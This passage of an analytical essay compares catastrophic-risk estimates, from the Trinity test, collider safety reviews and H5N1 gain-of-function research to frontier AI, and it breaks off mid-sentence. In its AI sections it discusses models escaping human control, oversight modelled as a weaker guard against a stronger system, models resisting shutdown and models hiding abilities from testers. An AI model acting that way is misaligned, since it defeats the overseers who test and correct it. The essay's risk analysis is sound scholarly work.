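The best-known estimate of the risk comes from an article by the novelist Pearl Buck in the *American Weekly* in March 1959, based on an interview with Compton. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), Compton said he had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe proved to be greater than three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Buck also quoted him as saying that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The two remarks are somewhat inconsistent, since the first implies that he would take that risk if it was small enough.

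Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's figure. LA-602 doesn't give a probability of catastrophe or anything a reader could use to derive one. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and said it was "far, far too large".

But as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected Buck's article, even though it portrayed him as gambling with the future of humanity. Kent infers that Compton probably did say what Buck reported, and that he regarded a risk of about three in a million as just acceptable in wartime. This is a reasonable inference about what Compton thought in 1959, but it is weak evidence that he set a limit before the test. People often remember their decisions as more orderly than they were, and Kent cites no wartime record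 of such a limit.

The number has also changed in retelling. Scientific American and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) both give one in three million, a ninth of Kent's figure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives three in 100,000, ten times Kent's figure.

### How Trinity fares on the four factors

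Singleton's four factors for grading a reckless killing help to show how the Trinity test differs from Russian roulette, although no court would have survived to apply them if the test had ignited the atmosphere.

In 1942, the physicists Compton and Oppenheimer pressed on for a very strong reason. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* explains that they feared German scientists would build a bomb for Hitler first. By July 1945, Germany had surrendered. The war with Japan continued, and President Truman wanted to know whether he had a working bomb before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam. These were serious reasons, but anyone who had justified the risk in 1942 by the danger from Hitler should have reconsidered it in 1945.

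Whether the Trinity test was riskier than Russian roulette depends on how one measures risk. If one takes Compton's three in a million at face value, a single pull in six-chamber roulette is about 55,000 times more likely to end in disaster. But roughly 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, meaning the average number if the same gamble could be repeated many times. The roulette player's one-in-six chance of killing one person amounts to a sixth of an expected death. The American cases do not establish which comparison should matter more.

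The scientists differed in their awareness of the risk. Bethe thought ignition was impossible, which would make him negligent at most under the Model Penal Code. If Compton believed his own figure, he knew he was taking a chance. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July they had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was trying to show that the hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to exaggerate the contrast, but the remark suggests he knew the earlier reasoning could have been wrong.

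Unlike a lookout on a footpath, the calculation could not itself make an accident less likely, because it had no effect on whether the air over New Mexico would ignite. It could protect people only if a bad result would have stopped the test. Compton's reported limit therefore matters even if he had no basis for the number. If he would have obeyed it, the calculation was a safeguard and not just a source of comfort. The exaggerated assumptions in LA-602 also suggest sincerity, since people who only want reassurance seldom bias their calculations against the answer they want.

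A sincere calculation of this kind should normally rule out extreme indifference. In New York after *Feingold*, prosecutors would have to prove that the physicists did not care whether people died, and scientists who would have cancelled the test over a bad result plainly did care. A German court would ask whether they seriously trusted that all would be well, and they had much better grounds for trust than a driver racing towards a blind junction. It is harder to say whether they were justified in taking any risk at all, because most of the people in danger lived in countries that had no say in the project, and almost nobody outside it knew about the test.

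But a careful physicist knows that careful physicists make mistakes. If he calculates a tiny risk and sincerely believes the result, but ignores the chance that he made a mistake, he may be disregarding a much larger risk than the one he calculated.

On 1 March 1954, for example, Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, which its designers expected to yield between four and eight megatons. It yielded fifteen because they had overlooked the contribution of lithium-7, a material in the bomb that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this error occurred in a hard science, in an experiment whose designers knew the stakes were high.

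### What the collider reviews could and couldn't rule out

In 1999, physicists again had to consider whether an experiment could end the world, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that the collisions might produce a black hole or destabilise empty space. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets until they had consumed the Earth.

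In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concluded that well-established physics excluded all three. They also looked for natural versions of the experiment. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for billions of years, sometimes with energies comparable to the collider's. If such collisions readily made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist in its present form. In a separate paper, Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz used a similar argument based on how rarely stars explode.

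These arguments give upper bounds on the risk, meaning the highest it could be without contradicting what astronomers see. The true risk could be zero. The table lists some published bounds for about ten years of running the collider, with the maximum expected deaths under each in a world of six billion people.

| Scenario and source | Upper bound on the probability | Expected deaths at that bound |
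|---|---|---|
| Collapse of the vacuum, Jaffe and colleagues | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ | effectively none |
| Strangelet, Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Strangelet, Dar and colleagues, main bound | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Strangelet, Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

Kent used the expected number of deaths to challenge the claim that the strangelet bounds were reassuring on their own. He thought the government would never have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Yet on standard principles of risk analysis, a tiny chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, but a step like that is needed to judge whether two in a hundred million is a small risk for an event of that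 size.

Kent also compared the bounds with British radiation policy, which treated a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people as unacceptable. Applying the same standard to the whole human population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He thought the limit might be nearer 10⁻²² if the lives of future generations count too. He accepted that the collider's scientific benefits could justify some risk, but he did not accept that they could make the risk negligible.

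Kent's criticism had some effect. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues said that bounds of one in 10,000 and one in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They later tightened the bounds tenfold, removed the reassurance and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. They relied instead on the physics, which Kent did not dispute. His objection therefore weakens the public case for the collider more than the case for running it.

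The laboratory's later conduct is better evidence for judging culpability than the original mistake. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh approval based on the revised review, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original. A person who cares about a danger can easily miscalculate it, but leaving the error in public view after someone has pointed it out is worse. Here, though, the laboratory could say that the error didn't affect its main argument.

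### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues go further than Kent. They argue that when a scientist calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result is really the probability *if the argument is sound*. To find the overall probability, one must add the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens anyway. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

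P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, and puts that chance at one in a thousand too. The total risk is then just under one in a billion from the case where the argument is sound, plus 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, from the case where it is flawed. That comes to slightly more than one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

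One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of how often scientific arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study suggesting that biomedical journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Dar's strangelet argument had about thirty steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the bound the argument was meant to establish.

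Experts missed a flaw in the case for RHIC's safety, even though the argument concerned the planet's survival. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so they would find their own planet intact even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw made no practical difference.

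The weak point in the method is the second of the reader's guesses, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is very hard to estimate. A flawed proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. If Konopinski had made a mistake about radiation, for example, the air might still have lost energy too fast to burn. Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that with no plausible way for a pencil to cause a catastrophe, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. An exploding bomb is different because Teller had a specific mechanism in mind.

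The best remedy is several independent arguments. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. Such black holes should decay at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth. If both arguments failed, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists published no odds for such a disaster, but that Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable, so nobody should treat the figure as the actual chance of disaster.

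The same equation allows a charitable reading of Compton's number. Suppose he thought there was one chance in a thousand that the ignition calculations were flawed, and three in a thousand that the air would burn if they were. Multiplying the two gives three in a million. There is no evidence that he reasoned this way, but if he did, the figure would make sense as a credence (a person's degree of belief) rather than a probability fixed by a known mechanism such as a revolver cylinder.

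A calculation most clearly rules out extreme indifference when the person has allowed for his own mistakes, invited others to look for them and still believes that the remaining risk is low enough for his purpose. If he quotes the calculated figure in public but privately believes the risk is higher, his culpability depends on the risk he believes in.

### A Compton constant for AI

Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for safer AI. In 2025 he proposed that AI companies make their own calculation of the probability that an extremely powerful AI system will escape human control, which he calls the Compton constant. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. He told the Guardian that his own calculations gave a 90 per cent chance that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He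 thought agreement on a figure among several companies would create the political will for global safety rules.

Tegmark and his students had just published a paper on part of the problem (Engels et al.). It models the supervision of AI as a contest between a weaker system that acts as a guard and a stronger one that tries to get past it. Across four test games, they estimated that the guard would have a 9 to 52 per cent chance of success against a much stronger system.

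A company would need much more than this to calculate a Compton constant. It would have to estimate how capable its future systems will be, how likely they are to try to escape, and whether its safeguards might all fail for the same reason. It would also have to show that results from games apply to real systems. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

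Konopinski and his colleagues could make the worst assumption wherever they were unsure and still find that the air would not burn. Doing the same with AI would probably lead to the conclusion that loss of control is certain, which would do little to help a company work out which systems are safer. Analysts would have to use their judgement instead, and the chance of a flawed argument would be far higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues explain that doubt about an argument raises a very low estimate and lowers a very high one, so it applies to Tegmark's 90 per cent as much as to a company's assurance that the risk is tiny.

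*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such rough figures. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and people who cannot avoid a decision have to use the best expert judgement available. This seems right, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a measurement. A Compton constant would still be a credence, like the personal estimates some AI developers have already given, but developers would have to write down their assumptions so that other people could check them.

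The companies would also need to decide beforehand what result is acceptable. Engels and colleagues note that American nuclear regulators require the chance of reactor core damage to stay below one in 10,000 a year. Compton's reported limit, if he really set one, served the same purpose for Trinity. If a company calculates its constant without first setting a figure at which it would stop, the result may inform the public but will not work as a precaution.

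## Enhanced influenza research: a disputed risk to people who never agreed

About ten years before Tegmark proposed a Compton constant for AI, scientists tried to calculate the chance that a flu laboratory would accidentally start a pandemic. One estimate was about 40 million times higher than another. The lower one came from a scientist whose laboratory did such research.

### Why the ferret experiments caused alarm

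H5N1 bird flu has killed around 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spreads between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it could spread between laboratory mammals. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* reports that Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different type of experiment, and that the US government funded the work.

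The animals were ferrets, the best available model for human flu. The researchers wanted to know whether H5N1 could evolve in nature to cause a human pandemic, and their results suggested that it could. But they had also made a virus that might cause one if it escaped. Fouchier called his strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

Critics first worried that publishing the methods would help someone make a weapon. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethics paper commissioned by the US National Institutes of Health, Selgelid (2016) recounts that a government advisory board recommended leaving the methods out, then approved revised papers in full. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped similar experiments from January 2012 to February 2013. The debate then turned to accidents, especially after US government laboratories mishandled anthrax, smallpox and H5N1. In October 2014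 the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Such work is called gain-of-function research, although the term also covers many experiments that could never cause a pandemic.

### Two estimates, 40 million times apart

Two months into the pause, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, showed how to estimate the danger. Marc Lipsitch was an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby worked at a health security centre in Baltimore. They began with accident records from American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Workers at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had caught four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year), a rate of about 0.2 per cent a year. Published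 models gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that a worker infected with a contagious new flu would start an outbreak that nobody could contain. The chance of an accidental pandemic, per laboratory per year, is therefore

0.2% × 5% = 0.01% at the low end, and 0.2% × 60% = 0.12% at the high end.

Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population, then about seven billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the new virus would kill between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected, which gives

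7 billion × 24% × 1% ≈ 17 million deaths, and 7 billion × 38% × 60% ≈ 1.6 billion deaths.

Multiplying the chance of a pandemic by its death toll gives between about 1,700 and 1.9 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work. The published range is 2,000 to 1.4 million. The article also puts the lowest pandemic toll at 2 million, but this looks like a mistake because its inputs give 17 million and its expected toll of 2,000 requires a similar number.

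In January 2015 Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that these figures ignored his laboratory's precautions. None of the infections in the American records involved a virus, so he started with a rate below one in 70,000 per worker per year. He then divided this by ten for airtight cabinets, training and other safeguards, and reduced it by 65 per cent for vaccination and by 80 per cent for prompt antiviral treatment:

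1/70,000 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 1 in 10 million per worker per year.

For the ten people with access to the laboratory, that is one infection in a million years. Fouchier also divided the 5 to 60 per cent chance of spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because the worker would be in quarantine, and by two because the virus had adapted to ferrets and not to people. He concluded that an infection would spread beyond the laboratory less than once in 33 billion years.

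| Per laboratory per year | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| A worker becomes infected | 2 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The infection then spreads | 0.05 to 0.6 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Both happen | 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The estimates differ by a factor of 2,000 on the chance of infection and 20,000 on the chance that an infection spreads, so the combined estimates differ by a factor of 40 million.

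### Which assumptions hold up

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, challenged almost every step of Fouchier's estimate. By a standard statistical rule, a record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with any rate up to three in 2,044, or about 0.15 per cent, so it does not show that the rate is below one in 2,044. The upper figure is close to the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby had used. They called Fouchier's factor of ten for safeguards arbitrary. Many workers in the accident records had already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so reducing the rate again for those measures counted them twice. They thought treatment and vaccination would make an infected worker five to eight times less contagious, not 100 times.

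Their best evidence came from three accidents in 2014 at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In each, staff took dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was safe. If that happened with an enhanced flu virus, the people exposed might be unvaccinated workers in another building, and nobody would know to treat or quarantine them. One mislabelled tube could get past most of Fouchier's safeguards at once, yet he treats them as separate barriers in his multiplication.

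Fouchier (2015) later conceded in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* that his factor of ten was an assumption that needed further analysis. He also accepted that vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu strains and that biosafety measures could not stop someone from stealing a virus, though he said his laboratory had other security against theft.

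Fouchier was replying to Klotz (2015), *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*. Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, accepted Fouchier's one-in-a-million chance of an infection for the sake of argument and applied it to 30 laboratories over ten years, which gives a 0.03 per cent chance of at least one infection. If an infection had a 10 per cent chance of causing a pandemic that would kill 140 million people, the expected toll would be 4,200 deaths. Fouchier objected that only a handful of laboratories did such work and that Klotz had ignored his much lower figure for spread. Using that figure instead of 10 per cent reduces the expected toll to less than one death. So even with Fouchier's infection rate, the estimate depends largely on whether his laboratory would notice an infected worker in time.

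The NIH also hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks independently. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the annual chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. Applying Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate to each of the 15 laboratories that Klotz counted under the funding pause gives a total of roughly 0.15 to 1.8 per cent. Applying Fouchier's highest figure gives less than one in two billion. The three estimates don't cover exactly the same experiments, but Gryphon's is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's. They may have overstated the danger from the best laboratories, but Fouchier's figure is too low to be a believable estimate of the whole risk.

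### What the experiments were supposed to achieve

Supporters of the work hoped it would help health officials recognise dangerous flu strains in animals and prepare vaccines earlier. Casadevall, Howard and Imperiale (2014), in *Reply to "Can limited scientific value of potential pandemic pathogen experiments"*, argued that the work had shown unequivocally that a highly lethal bird flu could become contagious in mammals. CDC scientists said they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that the ferret experiments had identified.

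Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that a mutation can be dangerous in one strain and harmless in another, and that nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu strain before it began spreading among people. The 2009 pandemic virus lacked one of the mutations that experts watched for. They also thought the research should be compared with other uses of the same money, such as broader surveillance, safer studies of flu biology, or better vaccines and treatments. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Galvani invoked the Nuremberg Code, which allows experiments that endanger life only if safer methods could not produce the same benefits. Casadevall and colleagues answered that public concern about flu might bring in enough money for both kinds of research.

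That answers the complaint about money but does not satisfy the Nuremberg test. If safer methods could provide most of the benefit, only the remaining benefit can justify the extra risk. Fouchier's claim that his ferret-adapted viruses would probably spread poorly among people also weakens the case for making them. Lipsitch and Inglesby illustrated this by supposing that a quarter of such strains would be dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, still very large, and three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false.

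Fouchier also pointed out that natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, so the next one was far more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory. That is a good reason to study flu, but it justifies these experiments only if they reduce the danger from natural flu by more than the danger they create.

### Whether the researchers were reckless

This work differs greatly from Russian roulette in its purpose and precautions. Fouchier hoped to prevent pandemics. His staff handled the virus through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets and worked in pairs with the animals. His institution had approved the experiments, American and Dutch inspectors checked the facility, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the US institute responsible for infectious disease research, concluded that the scientists had worked properly and safely. A prosecutor would struggle to prove extreme indifference even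 if the safeguards reduced the risk much less than Fouchier believed.

Even the critics' odds are closer to those of Singleton's drunk driver than to those of Russian roulette. Their estimate of 0.01 to 0.12 per cent a year is mostly below the one-in-a-thousand chance that Singleton thought could support manslaughter. The risk is serious because of the number of people who might die.

None of the people outside the laboratory had agreed to the risk. The laboratory workers had at least chosen their jobs, and had vaccines that most of the public did not. Selgelid reports the common objection that scientists should not impose serious risks on others who have not consented or had an adequate say in the decision. People in other countries had even less say, and Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that a government might first learn of such work abroad from a scientific journal.

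Lack of consent does not by itself raise the grade of the offense, since most victims of ordinary reckless killings never agreed to the risk either. Consent matters more to whether the risk was justified. Research that endangers strangers should offer a benefit they would share, and better protection against flu could qualify. But people in countries that could not afford the resulting vaccines would bear the danger with less of the benefit.

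Official approval helps a scientist show that he took the danger seriously, but it is weaker evidence that the risk was acceptable if the officials never tried to measure it. Lipsitch and Inglesby said the safety reviews of individual studies had not been quantitative.

### Relying on an estimate of one's own

If Fouchier was sure that his laboratory would cause an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years, he would be negligent at most under the Model Penal Code, which does not require him to accept his critics' estimate. In this respect he is in a better position than someone who plays Russian roulette, because nobody can honestly disagree about the odds of one cartridge in six chambers.

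But few people are that sure of a disputed estimate. Suppose a scientist who accepts Fouchier's figure gives just a 1 per cent chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is right. His overall credence in a disaster is then at least

1% × 0.01% = 1 in a million per laboratory per year.

That is more than 30,000 times Fouchier's highest figure and amounts to about 17 expected deaths a year. His overall credence would stay near Fouchier's figure only if he put the chance that the critics were right at no more than about one in three million. Lipsitch and Inglesby made a similar point when they cited Ord and colleagues on the chance that a risk model is wrong.

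Disagreement therefore lowers a person's culpability only as far as it actually changes what he believes. He cannot reduce it by picking the lowest risk estimate and ignoring the others. Published criticism can count against him, much as the passenger's warnings counted against Richard Pears.

The Code does not rule out an estimate just because the person relying on it made it himself, but a court would have reason to examine it more closely if he stood to gain from a low figure. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field with European and American funding and held a related patent. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people without a personal stake to direct the assessment, for the same reason that scientists do not review their own papers.

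Fouchier's conduct in the debate suggests he was sincere. He published every factor so that others could challenge it, conceded several weaknesses within three months, and said the government's planned assessment should replace his guesses with better numbers. However, he called his figures conservative even though he had no data for some of the largest reductions. He also published the calculation more than three years after announcing his results, so it could support restarting the research but is weak evidence of what he believed when he first made the virus.

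### From the 2014 pause to the 2026 ban

The US government lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and began reviewing risky proposals individually. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House issued an executive order that gave its science office 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The law firm Lathrop GPM says the order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in certain foreign countries and required agencies to prepare to suspend funding for such work at home until a new policy was ready.

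In a 2025 fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research*, White House officials complained that researchers "have not acknowledged the legitimate potential for societal harms". That is unfair to the field as a whole, because flu researchers had stopped work voluntarily in 2012 and Fouchier had drawn attention to the danger of his own virus. The dispute was mostly about how likely an accident was.

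The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) reports that it bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere in the world. Borderline projects can receive federal money only after a risk-benefit analysis and a review by an independent third-party body. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies have up to 120 days, until November, to issue detailed guidance.

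The independent review of borderline work largely removes the problem of scientists relying on their own estimates. The definitions are less satisfactory. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion. Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of the flu experiments, was more enthusiastic in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). He reads the ban as covering work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and he welcomed a footnote that extends it to mirror organisms.

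### The scientists who asked not to build mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet, would consist of mirror-image versions of the proteins, DNA and other molecules that all known life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade many of the body's immune defences and should not be built. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. One of those researchers, Kate Adamala, told Scientific American (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that she could already list the steps needed to build a mirror cell. She now fears that mirror bacteria could cause irreversible ecological damage and loss of life.

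These scientists were arguing against their own research, so their judgement of the danger is easier to trust than an estimate that would allow the work to continue. They also spoke early. Drew Endy, one of the signatories, told Stanford University (2024) that nobody had yet organised an attempt to build a mirror cell, which he estimated would cost about $500 million. By the time of the flu dispute, however, Fouchier had already made his virus, and the 2014 pause threatened up to 18 NIH projects and the careers of the people running them.

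The mirror-life scientists also gave up less than they would have under a ban on all related work. Another signatory, Mark Davis, said a whole mirror organism might be possible in ten or twenty years, and according to the Stanford interview, making individual mirror proteins carries none of the same risks and could be useful. Renouncing a distant project is easier than shutting down a working laboratory, so the warning does not prove that they would have stopped later.

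The American ban applies to federal funding, so it may not stop a company with $500 million of its own. The company's scientists might sincerely believe they could contain a mirror bacterium, but they could not plausibly claim they hadn't been warned.

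## Frontier AI: stated odds, precautions and the legal grade

Scientists warned about mirror bacteria before anyone had tried to build them. Executives of frontier AI companies have warned that their work could end in catastrophe while continuing it. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, using those warnings as evidence. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs write that the companies assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of everyone on Earth.

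The suit is civil, and the plaintiffs want the court to stop the companies, not punish them. But a prosecutor trying to prove recklessness would start with the same statements, because the prosecution would have to show that the defendants were aware of a risk to life.

### What the executives have said

How much a statement proves depends on when the speaker made it, what outcome he meant and whether he gave any odds. The plaintiffs quote the first five statements below, and CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports the last.

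| Speaker and date | Outcome | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, 2015 | "the end of the world" | "probably most likely" |
| Sam Altman, blog post, February 2015 | a threat to "the continued existence of humanity" | "probably the greatest" such threat, but no figure |
| Elon Musk, 2023 | "civilization destruction" | possible, but no figure |
| Google DeepMind, paper, 2025 | harms that "permanently destroy humanity" | possible, but no figure |
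| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI's future goes "really, really badly" | about 25 per cent |
| An Anthropic employee, 2026 | AI "could kill all humans" | 10 per cent |

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is the only chief executive in the table to give a number, and his description of the outcome is the vaguest. He put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four and, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the chance that it goes well at three in four. The bad outcome might be extinction, but it might also be a dictatorship or an economic collapse that kills few people. The plaintiffs say the threat Amodei has in mind includes a large biological attack, but they cite a news report from July 2023, two years before he gave the figure. If extinction counts as one of his bad outcomes, his credence in it was at most 25 per cent and could have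 been much lower.

Altman made his remark about the end of the world more than ten years ago, before he became OpenAI's chief executive. He added that "in the meantime" there would be great companies, so he may have been half joking. His blog post from the same year was serious, but calling something the greatest threat to humanity is not the same as saying it is likely. Musk said only that AI had the potential to destroy civilisation.

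Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that in September 2026 Amodei said AI might be able, within six to twelve months, to lead a swarm of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that could take over the whole internet. He gave no odds and did not predict any deaths. But a court would find it easier to connect this warning about next year's systems with a decision made this year than to use a remark from 2015.

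### What Anthropic told investors and users

Anthropic also described the danger when it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, devoting 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, these included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that might resist being shut down. The company also said its models might develop too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly. In an amendment on 10 November, it added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

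A company can't easily dismiss a statement to its investors as loose talk, the way an executive can with an interview. But American law requires companies to tell investors what might go wrong, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS that long lists of risks are common. A lawyer drafting such a list has good reason to include even remote dangers. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's managers had thought about a catastrophe, but weak evidence of how likely they considered it.

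Anthropic's assessment of a particular model was much less alarming. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model, the company rated the risk from misalignment as "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of things going very badly was about the entire future of AI, including other companies' systems and deliberate misuse, while the "low" risk rating in the system card was for one kind of danger from one model. Critics may see a contradiction, but whether an honest person could believe both depends on how the total risk is spread across many models.

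### Which act pulls the trigger

The court in *Malone* could treat three trigger pulls as one act because they were part of one short game. An AI company makes decisions over years about training, testing and release, and the odds depend on how many of those decisions a court counts together.

Suppose a company releases ten models, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is

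1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

Ten releases, each with a risk of about 1.8 per cent, would together carry the one-in-six risk of a single pull in Russian roulette, because 1 − (5/6)^(1/10) ≈ 0.018. The risk per release needed to reach that total is lower if the releases are counted across the whole industry, for example five companies with ten releases each.

| Total chance of catastrophe | Each of 10 releases | Each of 50 releases |
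|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 16.7% (one in six) | 1.8% | 0.36% |
| 25% | 2.8% | 0.57% |

Every figure for a single release falls between the odds Singleton gave for a drunk driver, one in a thousand, and for roulette, one in six. He did not say which killings in that range would be murder.

An even spread of risk across releases is also unrealistic. Each chamber of a revolver is equally likely to hold the cartridge, but newer AI models are usually more capable than older ones and may be more dangerous. If the total risk over ten releases is 25 per cent and the first nine carry only 0.1 per cent each, the tenth must carry about 24 per cent. Anyone who approved the tenth release would be taking a bigger risk than a roulette player, while those who approved the others would be taking a risk closer to the drunk driver's.

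Nobody can be sure beforehand which release will be the dangerous one. Rating a model's risk as "low" amounts to saying that it is not that release. An executive can sincerely believe this and still expect a dangerous model eventually, so Amodei's 25 per cent estimate is compatible with the Opus 5.5 system card.

They are compatible only if he has reason to trust the tests. Suppose he thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a new model could cause a catastrophe, and that his tests would catch four out of five such models. If the model passes, and harmless models always pass, the remaining chance is

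(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%.

A clean test result reduces the risk by four-fifths, to 1 per cent, which is still a large chance of killing a great many people. The reduction would be smaller if the model could hide its abilities from the testers.

Release may not be the first moment of danger anyway, since a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. The plaintiffs attack both stages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

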